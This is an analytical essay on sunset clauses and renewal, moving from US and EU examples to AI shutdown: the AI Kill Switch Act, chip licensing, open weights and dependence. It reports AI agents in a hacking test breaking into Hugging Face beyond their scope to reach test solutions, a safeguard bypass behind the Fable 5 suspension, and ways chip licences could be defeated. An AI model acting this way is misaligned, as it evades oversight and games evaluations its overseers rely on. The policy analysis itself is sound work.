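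House and Senate rules can block spending that lacks a current authorization, but lawmakers have often waived them. Letting an authorization expire therefore has very little effect, and committees have little reason to spend months on a renewal bill that might fail.

Congress consented to the $494 billion by voting on these appropriations, usually every year, which is a renewal decision of a kind. But it skipped the occasion to ask whether each programme works and whether its rules need changing. The Budget Office found no 2026 money for about two thirds of the expired authorizations. Some of those programmes may have ended, though the office warns that other appropriations could be paying for them.

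### Glyphosate and the rolling extension

The European Union approves the active ingredients of pesticides for fixed terms. It first approved glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, for ten years from July 2002.

| Period | Basis for the approval |
|---|---|
| July 2002 to June 2012 | First approval, ten years |
| July 2012 to December 2017 | Three extensions |
| December 2017 to December 2022 | Renewal for five years |
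| December 2022 to December 2023 | One extension |
| December 2023 to December 2033 | Renewal for ten years |

By the end of 2023, farmers in the EU had used glyphosate under extended approvals for about six and a half years. EU law requires the European Commission to extend an approval if the review is running late for reasons outside the manufacturer's control. Opponents therefore gain nothing by delaying the review, as with the continuation rule for American reactors.

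In late 2023 the EU's member states could not assemble the required majority for or against renewing glyphosate's approval, so the decision fell to the Commission, which renewed it. The Commission may well have been right. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, but the EU's food safety and chemicals agencies did not find that the evidence justified that classification. The earlier extensions are harder to defend, because each one kept glyphosate on the market before the review was complete.

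On 19 February 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission in three cases that environmental groups had brought over such extensions. The cases concerned glyphosate and two fungicides, boscalid and dimoxystrobin. The court held that extensions are temporary and exceptional, and that the Commission may not grant them automatically. It has to check whether the manufacturer contributed to the delay, for example by supplying incomplete data. The glyphosate ruling had no practical effect because the ten-year renewal had already replaced the disputed extension.

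In December 2025 the Commission proposed another solution. Most active ingredients would get approvals with no end date, and officials would re-examine them when there was a reason to. The most hazardous would keep fixed terms. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

The Commission has a fair point that routine reviews of harmless substances take up experts who could be examining dangerous ones. But the change would turn a sunset clause into a review clause, under which a pesticide stays on the market if officials do nothing. Under the 2025 rulings, opponents could at least go to court to challenge an approval that had continued past its expiry date.

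### Removing the date altogether

Legislators can also keep a temporary law by making it permanent. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and set an end date for 16 of its surveillance provisions. After the short extension described earlier, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006.

The other two kept an end date. One allowed wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the other let the FBI obtain business records. A "lone wolf" power, added in 2004 to watch foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group, also kept its end date. The later history of these three powers suggests what Congress gave up by removing the end dates from the other 14.

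In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using the business-records provision to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The provision was due to expire on 1 June 2015, so defenders of surveillance needed a bill to keep it. If it had been permanent, Congress would have needed a new law to stop the collection. A day after the power lapsed, its defenders accepted a bill that renewed it but ended the bulk collection. In March 2020 all three powers lapsed again. The House and the Senate passed different renewal bills and never reconciled them. Investigations that had begun before the lapse could still use the powers.

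The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is a harder case, since its most important provision is a ban. It came into force in 1970 and forbids all but five of its members to have nuclear weapons, while the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Because some governments had been unwilling to give up the weapons forever, the treaty provided for a conference after 25 years to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

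At the 1995 conference, the United States and its allies wanted an indefinite extension. Several states without nuclear weapons preferred fixed periods, which would have let them make later renewals depend on progress in disarmament. On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In return, the states that had hesitated got stronger review conferences every five years, a list of disarmament goals (including a nuclear test ban), and a resolution on the Middle East.

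They could use their bargaining power only once. Governments adopted a test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force, and the review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without an agreed final document. Even so, the extension was probably the right decision. Without it, the legal barrier to new nuclear states would have lapsed, and disarmament would hardly have become easier.

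### Section 702: a law that lapsed while the collection went on

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without individual warrants. The agencies also collect messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search those messages. Congress has renewed the law repeatedly since 2008, most recently for two years in 2024.

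That term ended on 20 April 2026. President Trump wanted an 18-month extension without changes. Early on 17 April, House leaders tried to pass a five-year renewal with revisions and then the 18-month version, but about 20 Republicans joined most Democrats to block both. The House then agreed to an extension until 30 April, and the Senate passed it the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30* (2026).

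The House passed a three-year renewal on 29 April, 235 to 191, but attached an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency. The Senate voted 52 to 47 on 5 June against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702*. By then a further extension had moved the end date to 12 June. The House rejected another short extension on 11 June, 198 to 218, and the law lapsed the next day.

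The agencies kept collecting after Section 702 lapsed. Each year a special court approves certifications that set out what they may collect. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the law lets collection continue until a certification expires, even if the law itself has lapsed. The court had approved the latest certification on 17 March 2026, so the agencies had about nine more months. If the government obtains its yearly approval just before a lapse, it can keep collecting for almost a full year. In November, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not caused a substantial fall in collection.

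The lapse carried some legal risk. Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* quotes the Republican senator Chuck Grassley, who warned beforehand that litigation might interrupt collection. Clayton also argued for a quick renewal because companies might stop complying. But a deadline puts much less pressure on officials if the work can continue for nine months afterward than if it must stop overnight.

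The House's refusal in June owed more to a dispute over personnel than to a review of the programme. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting intelligence director, and Democrats would not back an extension while he held the post. Clayton replaced him in July. Trump then said he would oppose renewal unless Congress also passed his elections bill, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

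The public lacked some of the best evidence about how the programme was working. When the court approved the March certification, it reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the safeguards the law requires. The government had to publish the opinion or a summary by 13 September under the law, but had not done so by late October.

Supporters of the programme have tried to get it renewed before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, and says the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. To oppose the renewal, members would have to vote against the whole defence budget, and they would get no separate vote on requiring a warrant to search Americans' messages. As of 18 November,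 negotiators had not settled whether to include the renewal. If they leave it out, the date that matters is 17 March 2027, when the certification expires.

### When the end date holds

The federal assault-weapons ban is the clearest American example of a law that ended because Congress didn't renew it. Starting in September 1994, it barred companies from making certain semi-automatic guns for civilians, along with magazines holding more than ten rounds. People could keep and resell the ones they already owned.

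In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension of the federal assault weapons ban to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The National Rifle Association, the main gun-rights lobby, then turned against the bill, and the Senate rejected it by 90 votes to 8. President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension, but the House never voted on one, and the ban expired on 13 September.

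Ten years had not been enough to show whether the 1994 federal assault weapons ban worked. An evaluation for the Justice Department, led by the criminologist Christopher Koper, concluded in 2004 that the effect on gun violence was likely to be small at best, and perhaps too small to measure reliably. Millions of large-capacity magazines made before the ban were still in circulation, so it had not yet had its full effect. Legislators who wanted the ban to end did not need stronger evidence, because it would expire unless Congress renewed it.

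A federal regulator refused to renew the licence for the Edwards Dam, on the Kennebec River in Maine. The dam dated from 1837 and blocked salmon, sturgeon and other fish from reaching their spawning grounds. Its licence expired at the end of 1993, and the owner kept generating electricity on yearly licences while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission considered renewal. In November 1997 the commissioners voted 2 to 1 to refuse and ordered the owner to remove the dam. The commission had never before ordered the removal of a dam whose owner wanted to keep it running.

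The licensing standard had changed since the owner received the old licence. In 1986 Congress had told the commission to give fish, wildlife and recreation equal consideration with power, so at renewal the commission judged a structure from the 1830s by the values of the 1990s. Jefferson wanted expiry dates to have roughly this effect, and the NRC mostly avoids it in its reactor reviews.

Even then, the dam came down through a settlement. The owner disputed the order, then agreed in 1998 to give the dam to the state. A shipbuilder downstream and the owners of dams upstream paid more than $7 million to remove the dam and restore the fish. The upstream owners got more time to build fish passages at their own dams. Workers breached the dam on 1 July 1999.

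In both cases, stopping caused little disruption. The end of the gun ban closed no factories, and the dam supplied about a tenth of one percent of Maine's electricity. The same was true of the Patriot Act powers that lapsed in 2020. The government had already shut down its programme for collecting phone records under the 2015 law and had never used the lone-wolf power. Taiwan's last reactor also supplied little of the island's electricity by the time it closed.

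Both endings also had organised supporters. Gun-rights groups had worked for years to end the ban. Anglers and conservation groups fought the dam's renewal with help from the state government, which wanted the river open. Neither the ban nor the dam had anything like a section 702 certification to keep it going after the decision. The dam's yearly licences lasted only until the commissioners refused renewal.

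These few cases were chosen because something ended, so they can't show how often a permission survives even when ending it would cause little disruption. But the state reviews fit the same pattern, since the agencies that Texas and most other states terminated in the early years were mostly minor. Glyphosate, by contrast, had become part of ordinary farming by its first end date. Shutt reports that Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee and wanted section 702 extended, said in 2026 that it supplied well over half the items in the president's daily briefing. None of these cases had an unusually strict end date. The disruption that stopping on that date would cause seems to have mattered more than how firmly the law was written.

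## Keeping the ability to shut a technology down

A society has a real choice at renewal only if it has prepared long in advance to shut the technology down. It needs a reliable way to stop the technology, someone with the authority to order a shutdown and enforce it, and a backup that lets people manage while the technology is off.

A lapsed permission gives regulators at most the legal authority to shut a technology down. Operators at Diablo Canyon can shut down a reactor within seconds, and the NRC can order them to, but California would then have to replace about a tenth of its electricity. If an AI model is available for anyone to download, many of its users could switch to another product, but nobody can turn off the copies already downloaded.

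Strength in one part does little to offset weakness in another. In the earlier example, *r* depended partly on the chance that overseers can still stop the technology. If stopping it requires the switch, the authority and the backup, and each has an independent 0.9 chance of being adequate, the chance of being able to stop it is about 0.73. If the backup's chance falls to 0.3, the overall chance falls to about 0.24, and perfecting the switch and the authority would raise it only to 0.3.

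### Saving for the shutdown while the plant still earns

When a reactor closes, its owner stops earning money from it and has to pay to remove the radioactive parts and clean up the site, which can cost around a billion dollars. An owner without savings would want to keep an old plant running to put off the bill. A regulator might also hesitate to close a plant whose owner couldn't afford the clean-up.

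Rules the NRC adopted in 1988 require owners to show that they will have the money to decommission their plants. They can set aside the full amount in advance, obtain a guarantee or insurance, or pay into a decommissioning fund while the plant operates. The fund sits in a trust outside the owner's control, and the owner must report its balance to the NRC at least every two years.

Suppose the work will cost $1 billion and the fund earns 2 percent a year above inflation. An owner who makes equal payments for 40 years must pay in about $17 million a year. But if regulators close the plant after 20 years, the fund will hold only about $400 million. If regulators could refuse to renew the licence after three years, the owner would have to pay in about $327 million a year to have the full amount ready by then. Owners of a technology with short licence terms would therefore have to provide most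 of the fund near the start.

When the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant closed early, in 2014, its decommissioning fund held little more than half of the estimated $1.24 billion cost. Entergy planned to leave the plant standing for decades while the fund grew, but NorthStar, a demolition company, bought the plant in 2019 and promised to finish the work much sooner.

Decommissioning funds are only a partial model for AI, because they cover the cost of taking a plant apart but not of replacing its electricity. Switching off an AI model costs little, and most of the expense comes from what its users have to do next. An equivalent fund would therefore pay to keep older systems working, train staff who could take over, and rehearse the change. Two features of decommissioning funds are worth copying: the owner pays in while the technology is still profitable, and it can't spend the money on anything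 else.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

American AI developers have no general legal duty to keep a working way to shut their systems down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed such a duty on 23 July 2026 in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. The Secretary of Homeland Security would administer the act through the department's cybersecurity agency.

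The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

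The revenue test could leave out the newest models. Under a literal reading, the bill would not cover a model released in June 2026 until January 2027 at the earliest, because the model earned nothing in 2025. The Secretary could avoid this by treating all of a company's models as one technology. The bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and the new definitions can be stricter or looser. By contrast, the official who reviewed the FRONTIER Act's coverage thresholds could only raise them.

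A covered company would have to be able to:

- stop the system from processing requests;
- cut off users' access;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky;
- shut the system down completely.

When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. This is the bill's weakest point, because it requires a shutdown switch but lets the Secretary decide whether to require a backup.

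The government would not have a button of its own. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, officials would issue an order and the company would carry it out. The Secretary could do this only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
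- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires actual harm, so the Secretary could act on early signs of trouble. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and notify users where possible. It must then confirm that it has complied, and inspectors would check that it had.

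The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order has no end date, so deadlock would keep the system off. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, by contrast, lapse unless the Secretary makes new findings.

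Under the bill, defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. At the higher rate, a year of defiance would cost $7.3 billion, which a company might be willing to pay if the model earned more than that, although the government could also ask a court to intervene. Under a more worrying provision, a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed in an emergency might therefore escape any penalty. Testing switches beforehand would be the best protection against such a failure, but the bill doesn't expressly require it.

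A covered incident, rather than a date, triggers the Secretary's power. If none occurs, the technology continues indefinitely, even if its benefits have disappeared or voters no longer want it. The bill therefore can't replace a sunset clause, but the switch it requires would make a lapse under another law easier to enforce.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members took office in January 2027. House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest post, so he will have more influence if he has to reintroduce it.

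### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to two events that summer, the break-in at Hugging Face and the suspension of Fable 5. The bill's text seems to fit neither event very well.

In the internal test that led to the break-in, OpenAI had prompted its agents to attack computer systems. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). They combined several security flaws in OpenAI's research environment and Hugging Face's systems, and eventually reached a Hugging Face database that contained solutions to the test.

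Broadband Breakfast contrasts these facts with two limits in the bill. The bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it or provoking it to misbehave. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others.

The government could reasonably answer the first point by noting that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a test is hardly controlled once the system is inside another company's servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a test. It could also argue that the agents had pursued the goal it gave them. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that by most accounts the system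 had done what it was directed to do. OpenAI had prompted the agents to hack, but the attack on Hugging Face went beyond the intended scope.

The other limit is harder to get around, since an unreleased model has no customers or revenue. GPT-5.6 Sol might not have qualified either, because the revenue test is based on the previous year's revenue.

Excluding tests makes sense because developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and they would test less if every bad result could lead to a federal shutdown. But the exclusion could end as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment. The bill could also cover powerful models that a company uses only internally, as Amodei's proposal for risk assessments does.

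Even then, a federal order would probably have come too late to prevent the break-in. The company would have had 15 days to report the incident, and the Secretary would have needed time to consult two other officials. The duty to maintain a switch might have helped more, because OpenAI could have used the switch immediately if its staff had noticed what the agents were doing.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

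The United States had already forced a leading AI model offline without the bill. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes an order to deny both models to all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees.

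The order allowed Americans to keep using the models. But Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The shutdown took less than five hours. By 9:59 that evening, requests to the two models returned an error that directed users to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to aicentral's *Grounded*.

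The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the technique could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts and concludes that the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

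Others also doubted Commerce's legal authority. The department had used export control law, which normally governs what companies send abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries but applied to every foreign national. Someone who uses a model over the internet also never receives its weights, so it is unclear whether the developer has exported anything. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June.

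A week later the government lifted the controls. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes an 18-day standoff that ended when the government lifted the controls. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

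Most users could switch to Anthropic's older models, which stayed online, or to competitors' models, but some lost work. A reviewer at the technology site ServeTheHome wrote in *Anthropic halts access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that one of his projects had stopped because the older Claude models were much less accurate at it. Prominent security researchers asked the government to reverse the order. In *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy*, the consultancy Gartner urged technology executives to pay for backup options immediately.

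The interruption was bearable partly because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Few organisations could have come to depend on it, and the models they had used the week before were still running. If a permission covering all advanced models lapsed, those older models might become unavailable too, and users would need a backup such as ordinary software or trained staff. The suspension is good evidence that a developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, but weak evidence that a society could stop using advanced AI.

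The Anthropic case also shows why a shutdown switch should be selective. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so an order aimed at some users cut off all of them. The bill's requirement to suspend particular users would help only if companies could also identify them.

The bill might not have allowed this order. Researchers had shown that someone could bypass the safeguards, but the model had not caused deaths or large losses, hidden anything from its monitors or escaped control. If Congress wants a power that covers dangerous models with weak safeguards, as Lieu's office suggested, it needs to add that as a separate ground with its own standard of evidence.

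### Chips that slow down unless someone renews their licence

A shutdown order works only if the company carries it out and its switch functions. Some researchers have proposed a design that depends less on the company and its switch, in which AI chips run at full speed only while they hold a valid digital licence. This is often called offline licensing, because a chip can check its licence without an internet connection.

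A typical design works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and stores a public key in it. The licensing authority keeps the matching private key secret.
2. The authority issues a licence for that chip, allowing a certain amount of use, and signs it with the private key.
3. The chip uses the public key to check the signature. It also checks that the licence is new, so that the owner can't use an old one twice.
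4. A meter in the chip counts down as it works.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip drops to a reduced level of function or stops, until it receives another licence.

The licence works as a sunset clause that the chip itself enforces. If nobody acts, or if overseers can't agree, the computing power runs down.

| Situation | Switch that someone must press | Licence that someone must renew |
|---|---|---|
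| Nobody acts | The system keeps running | The chips slow down or stop |
| Overseers can't agree | The system keeps running | The chips slow down or stop |
| The operator ignores an order | The system may keep running | The chips slow down unless the operator can defeat the protection |
| Danger appears suddenly | The system can stop within hours | The chips run until they have used their allowance |

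The last row is a reason to have both. If each licence allows 90 days of full use and the chips renew at different times, the chips will have an average of about 45 days of full use left when the authority refuses further licences. A half-busy chip's licence will last twice as long, since the meter counts use instead of days.

Shorter licences would stop the chips sooner but cause more accidental stoppages. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each needing four licences a year, and one renewal in a thousand fails because of an error. That would cause about 400 accidental stoppages a year, compared with about 5,200 if the licences were weekly. These failures would do less damage if chips slowed down gradually instead of stopping at once.

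The idea is still mostly a design. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) argued that manufacturers could add a basic version to some existing chips by updating their firmware, the software built into them. Petrie found public documents suggesting that Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, already had the necessary security features. He thought such chips might support licensing within a year. In 2025 he proposed a stronger version that puts thousands of separate licence checks into each chip, so that disabling a few would achieve nothing.

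Parts of the system already exist in commercial products. Intel, for example, has sold server processors with extra features that customers can activate by buying a digital certificate. But no major manufacturer is known to sell AI chips that need a renewable government licence to keep working.

Someone with physical possession of such a chip and enough money and skill might defeat its protection, and a thief or corrupt official might obtain the signing key. Petrie thought that physical attacks would be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, which matters because training a leading model takes very large numbers of them. A bigger limitation for now is that many chips already in data centres lack this protection, so new rules would take years to cover most of the world's computing power unless manufacturers could update the older chips.

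### Who should hold the switch

Many critics of the Fable 5 order objected to how the government used its power. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, noted that the American and British governments had reviewed the model before its release. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Anthropic was already in court with the government over another dispute, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

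R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether officials can now stop an American AI company whenever somebody reports a flaw, which every model has. The worry is fair, but it isn't a decisive objection to a kill-switch law, because the government has already shown that it can force a model offline under a law written for other purposes. A new statute could at least define the grounds for a shutdown, require a published finding and give the company a prompt hearing. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set standards and a process, and Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair procedure.

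The Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress and allows an appeal to a court, but the Secretary alone decides whether an incident has occurred, and a shutdown order could last for years. An end date for each order would force officials to justify a long shutdown. Klaassen and Frazier warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it remains "dangerously unclear" who should be able to use a kill switch, on what and when.

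Thierer also worries that companies would treat the government's requirements as a "false baseline of safety" and stop trying to do better than their competitors. This could happen with detailed rules about how to build a switch. It seems less likely with a simple duty to stop a system when ordered, because a company could still compete on how quickly and selectively it did so. Mark Beall, who leads a group that supports the bill, expects customers to have more trust in developers who can shut down their systems.

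Chip licences would concentrate power even more, since whoever held the key could slow data centres around the world. In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued against building kill switches into chips because hackers and hostile states could exploit the switches.

One reply is to have chips accept a licence only if several independent parties have signed it, such as a regulator, a court and an international body. The more signatures required, the easier it is to refuse. Suppose there are five parties, each with an independent 70 percent chance of refusing a harmful use and a 10 percent chance of refusing a benign one by mistake. The last column applies the earlier formula for the value of being able to stop, 6*r* − 7*s*.

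| Signatures needed | Harmful use refused (*r*) | Benign use refused (*s*) | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party decides alone | 70% | 10% | 3.5 |
| Three of five | 84% | 1% | 5.0 |
| Four of five | 97% | 8% | 5.2 |
| All five | Over 99% | 41% | 3.1 |

Requiring signatures from three or four of the five parties is better than trusting one party, and it prevents a single government from shutting down the chips by withholding its signature. Requiring all five gives each party a veto, so mistaken or hostile refusals become common. The advantage over a single signer depends on the parties judging independently. If one government appoints all five, or all five rely on the same faulty evidence, the arrangement may be little better.

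### Stopping services that depend on AI

A shutdown could harm people even if officials act in good faith. If a hospital uses an AI system to read scans or a bank uses one to detect fraud, switching it off might do more damage in the first few days than leaving it on. The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but an emergency order would only have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The bill should also require the Secretary to weigh the harm a shutdown would cause before issuing an emergency order.

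In many cases, it would help to start with gradual measures, such as blocking new customers, disabling the dangerous ability or keeping the system running only for a short list of essential services. Officials might not have time for these if the system was already causing harm. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) begins with a scenario in which a rogue AI disables air traffic control, attacks the electricity grid and changes the passwords on its own servers. A switch that depended on those servers would not work. Officials would need another way to cut off the computing power, and airports and power companies would need to carry on without the system.

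Companies that provide or depend on AI for essential services will manage a shutdown only if they have practised for it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires nuclear plants to hold large emergency exercises every two years, although serious accidents are rare. AI companies and their customers could hold similar drills, switching to the backup for a few hours and recording what failed. Each drill would cost money and cause some disruption, so it makes sense to begin with services where a failure could kill people. The drills would also give overseers a realistic estimate of the expense and disruption of refusing reauthorization, before they are under pressure to decide.

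### Copies that nobody can switch off

None of these measures works well for a model whose weights the developer has published. The developer can't recall the copies, so it could not meet the Kill Switch Act's central requirement. When updating the bill's definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how developers make weights available, but the bill does not solve the problem.

Shutting down one model achieves less when others have the same ability, as the Fable 5 suspension shows. Anthropic tested other models on the task that had alarmed the government and found that Kimi K2.7 could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, has published the weights of models in its K2 series. If Anthropic's test was fair, suspending Fable 5 did not take that ability away from attackers. But Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better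 than any other model, so suspending Mythos 5 might have mattered more.

In the earlier example, being able to stop a harmful technology was worth 6*r*. If half of the harm comes from copies that no one can shut down, that ability is worth only 3*r*. The figure could be even lower, because law-abiding users would lose the technology first and people who want to do harm have the strongest reason to switch to a copy.

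Governments could still order cloud companies to stop running a dangerous model and websites to stop distributing it, which would make it harder to use on a large scale. The authority could use chip licences to limit the computing power available for running copies, but with a simple licence it couldn't see what a chip was being used for. It would have to slow down harmless work as well, or require some way of checking how the chips were used, which would considerably reduce privacy. Smaller models can also run on ordinary computers that no AI chip licence would cover.

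Publishing the weights of a powerful model is irreversible, so it should require approval first. This requirement would have a real drawback, because open models let researchers study AI closely and let users avoid depending on a few companies. One compromise is to offer a new model only as a hosted service for its first year or two. The developer could still withdraw it if serious problems appeared, and overseers would have evidence from real use before deciding whether to allow publication.

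## When the technology changes its overseers

A shutdown switch is useful only if the people in charge are still willing and able to order a shutdown. Emergency powers can take that ability away through arrests or new electoral rules, as El Salvador's history suggests. A technology might have the same effect without anyone planning it, by becoming hard to live without or by changing what overseers know and whom they listen to.

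The objection to expiry dates runs as follows:

1. Renewal restrains a technology only if its overseers could refuse.
2. To refuse, they need information that doesn't depend on the licence holder, a cost of stopping that society can bear, a judgement that the licence holder hasn't formed for them, and the power to enforce a stop.
3. A transformative technology weakens all four between the grant and the renewal.
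4. A renewal therefore shows neither that people consent to the technology nor that it is safe.

It is hard to deny that a restraint needs a real power to refuse, or that refusing takes roughly these four things. People disagree about whether and how much the technology weakens them. A technology that frightens its overseers also changes them, but it makes them more likely to refuse.

### What happens if *r* keeps falling

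In terms of the earlier examples, the objection is that *r*, the chance that overseers refuse a harmful technology, falls from one renewal to the next. Suppose *r* is the product of four independent chances, one for each condition that overseers need. If each chance is 0.9 at the first renewal, *r* is about 0.66. If each has fallen to 0.7 by the second, *r* is about 0.24, even though each condition is still likely to hold.

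Frequent renewals don't necessarily make up for this. The table shows the chance that a harmful technology is still legal after each vote, first if *r* stays at one half, and then if it starts at one half and halves at each later vote.

| Renewal | Still legal, *r* steady | Still legal, *r* halving |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 25% | 38% |
| Third | 13% | 33% |
| Fourth | 6% | 31% |

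If *r*, the chance that overseers refuse renewal at a given vote, stays constant, they will almost certainly stop the technology eventually. But if *r* starts at one half and halves with each vote, there is about a 29 percent chance that they never will, however many votes they hold. When the votes are independent and none is certain to end in refusal, eventual refusal is guaranteed only if the successive values of *r* add up to infinity. In the halving case they add up to 1, so the early renewals matter far more than the later ones.

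As *r* falls, a renewal also becomes weaker evidence that a technology is safe. Suppose again that a technology has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, and that overseers mistakenly refuse 10 percent of benign technologies. If *r*, the share of harmful technologies they refuse, is 90 percent, a renewal lowers the chance that this one is harmful to about 5 percent. If *r* is 50 percent, the chance falls only to 19 percent, and if *r* is 10 percent, it stays at 30 percent. The objection's conclusion is therefore right only if overseers can no longer tell harmful technologies from benign ones. If they still can to some degree, a renewal is weak evidence of safety.

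### Whether people could still stop using AI

Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 56 percent of American voters said they had used AI in the previous two months (Newsmax, *Poll*, 2026).

These figures measure use, not dependence. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes could stop tomorrow. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 came closer to testing dependence, and most users coped, but they could still use older models.

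Investors may depend on AI more than users do. By December 2025 AI had become a major driver of the American stock market, and the chipmaker Nvidia had become the first company worth $5 trillion, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's technology adviser, warned that a "reversal" on AI investment could cause a recession, as Weigel (2025) reports in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Overseers will probably hear the same warning before any vote on renewal, and it could persuade them even if they and their voters dislike the technology.

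Rivalry with other countries also makes it harder to stop a technology. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey of 2,051 American adults. Most worried that AI models would harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely, mainly because they thought the United States had to compete and develop AI faster than China. For this reason, overseers could find it too hard to refuse reauthorization even before anyone relies on the technology in daily life.

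Dependence can also grow before it shows up in usage figures. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls one cause anticipatory disinvestment. Companies and workers who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the human skills it requires, even if the AI can't yet do the job. A hospital that stops training radiologists in the first year of a three-year licence won't have new ones ready when the licence expires.

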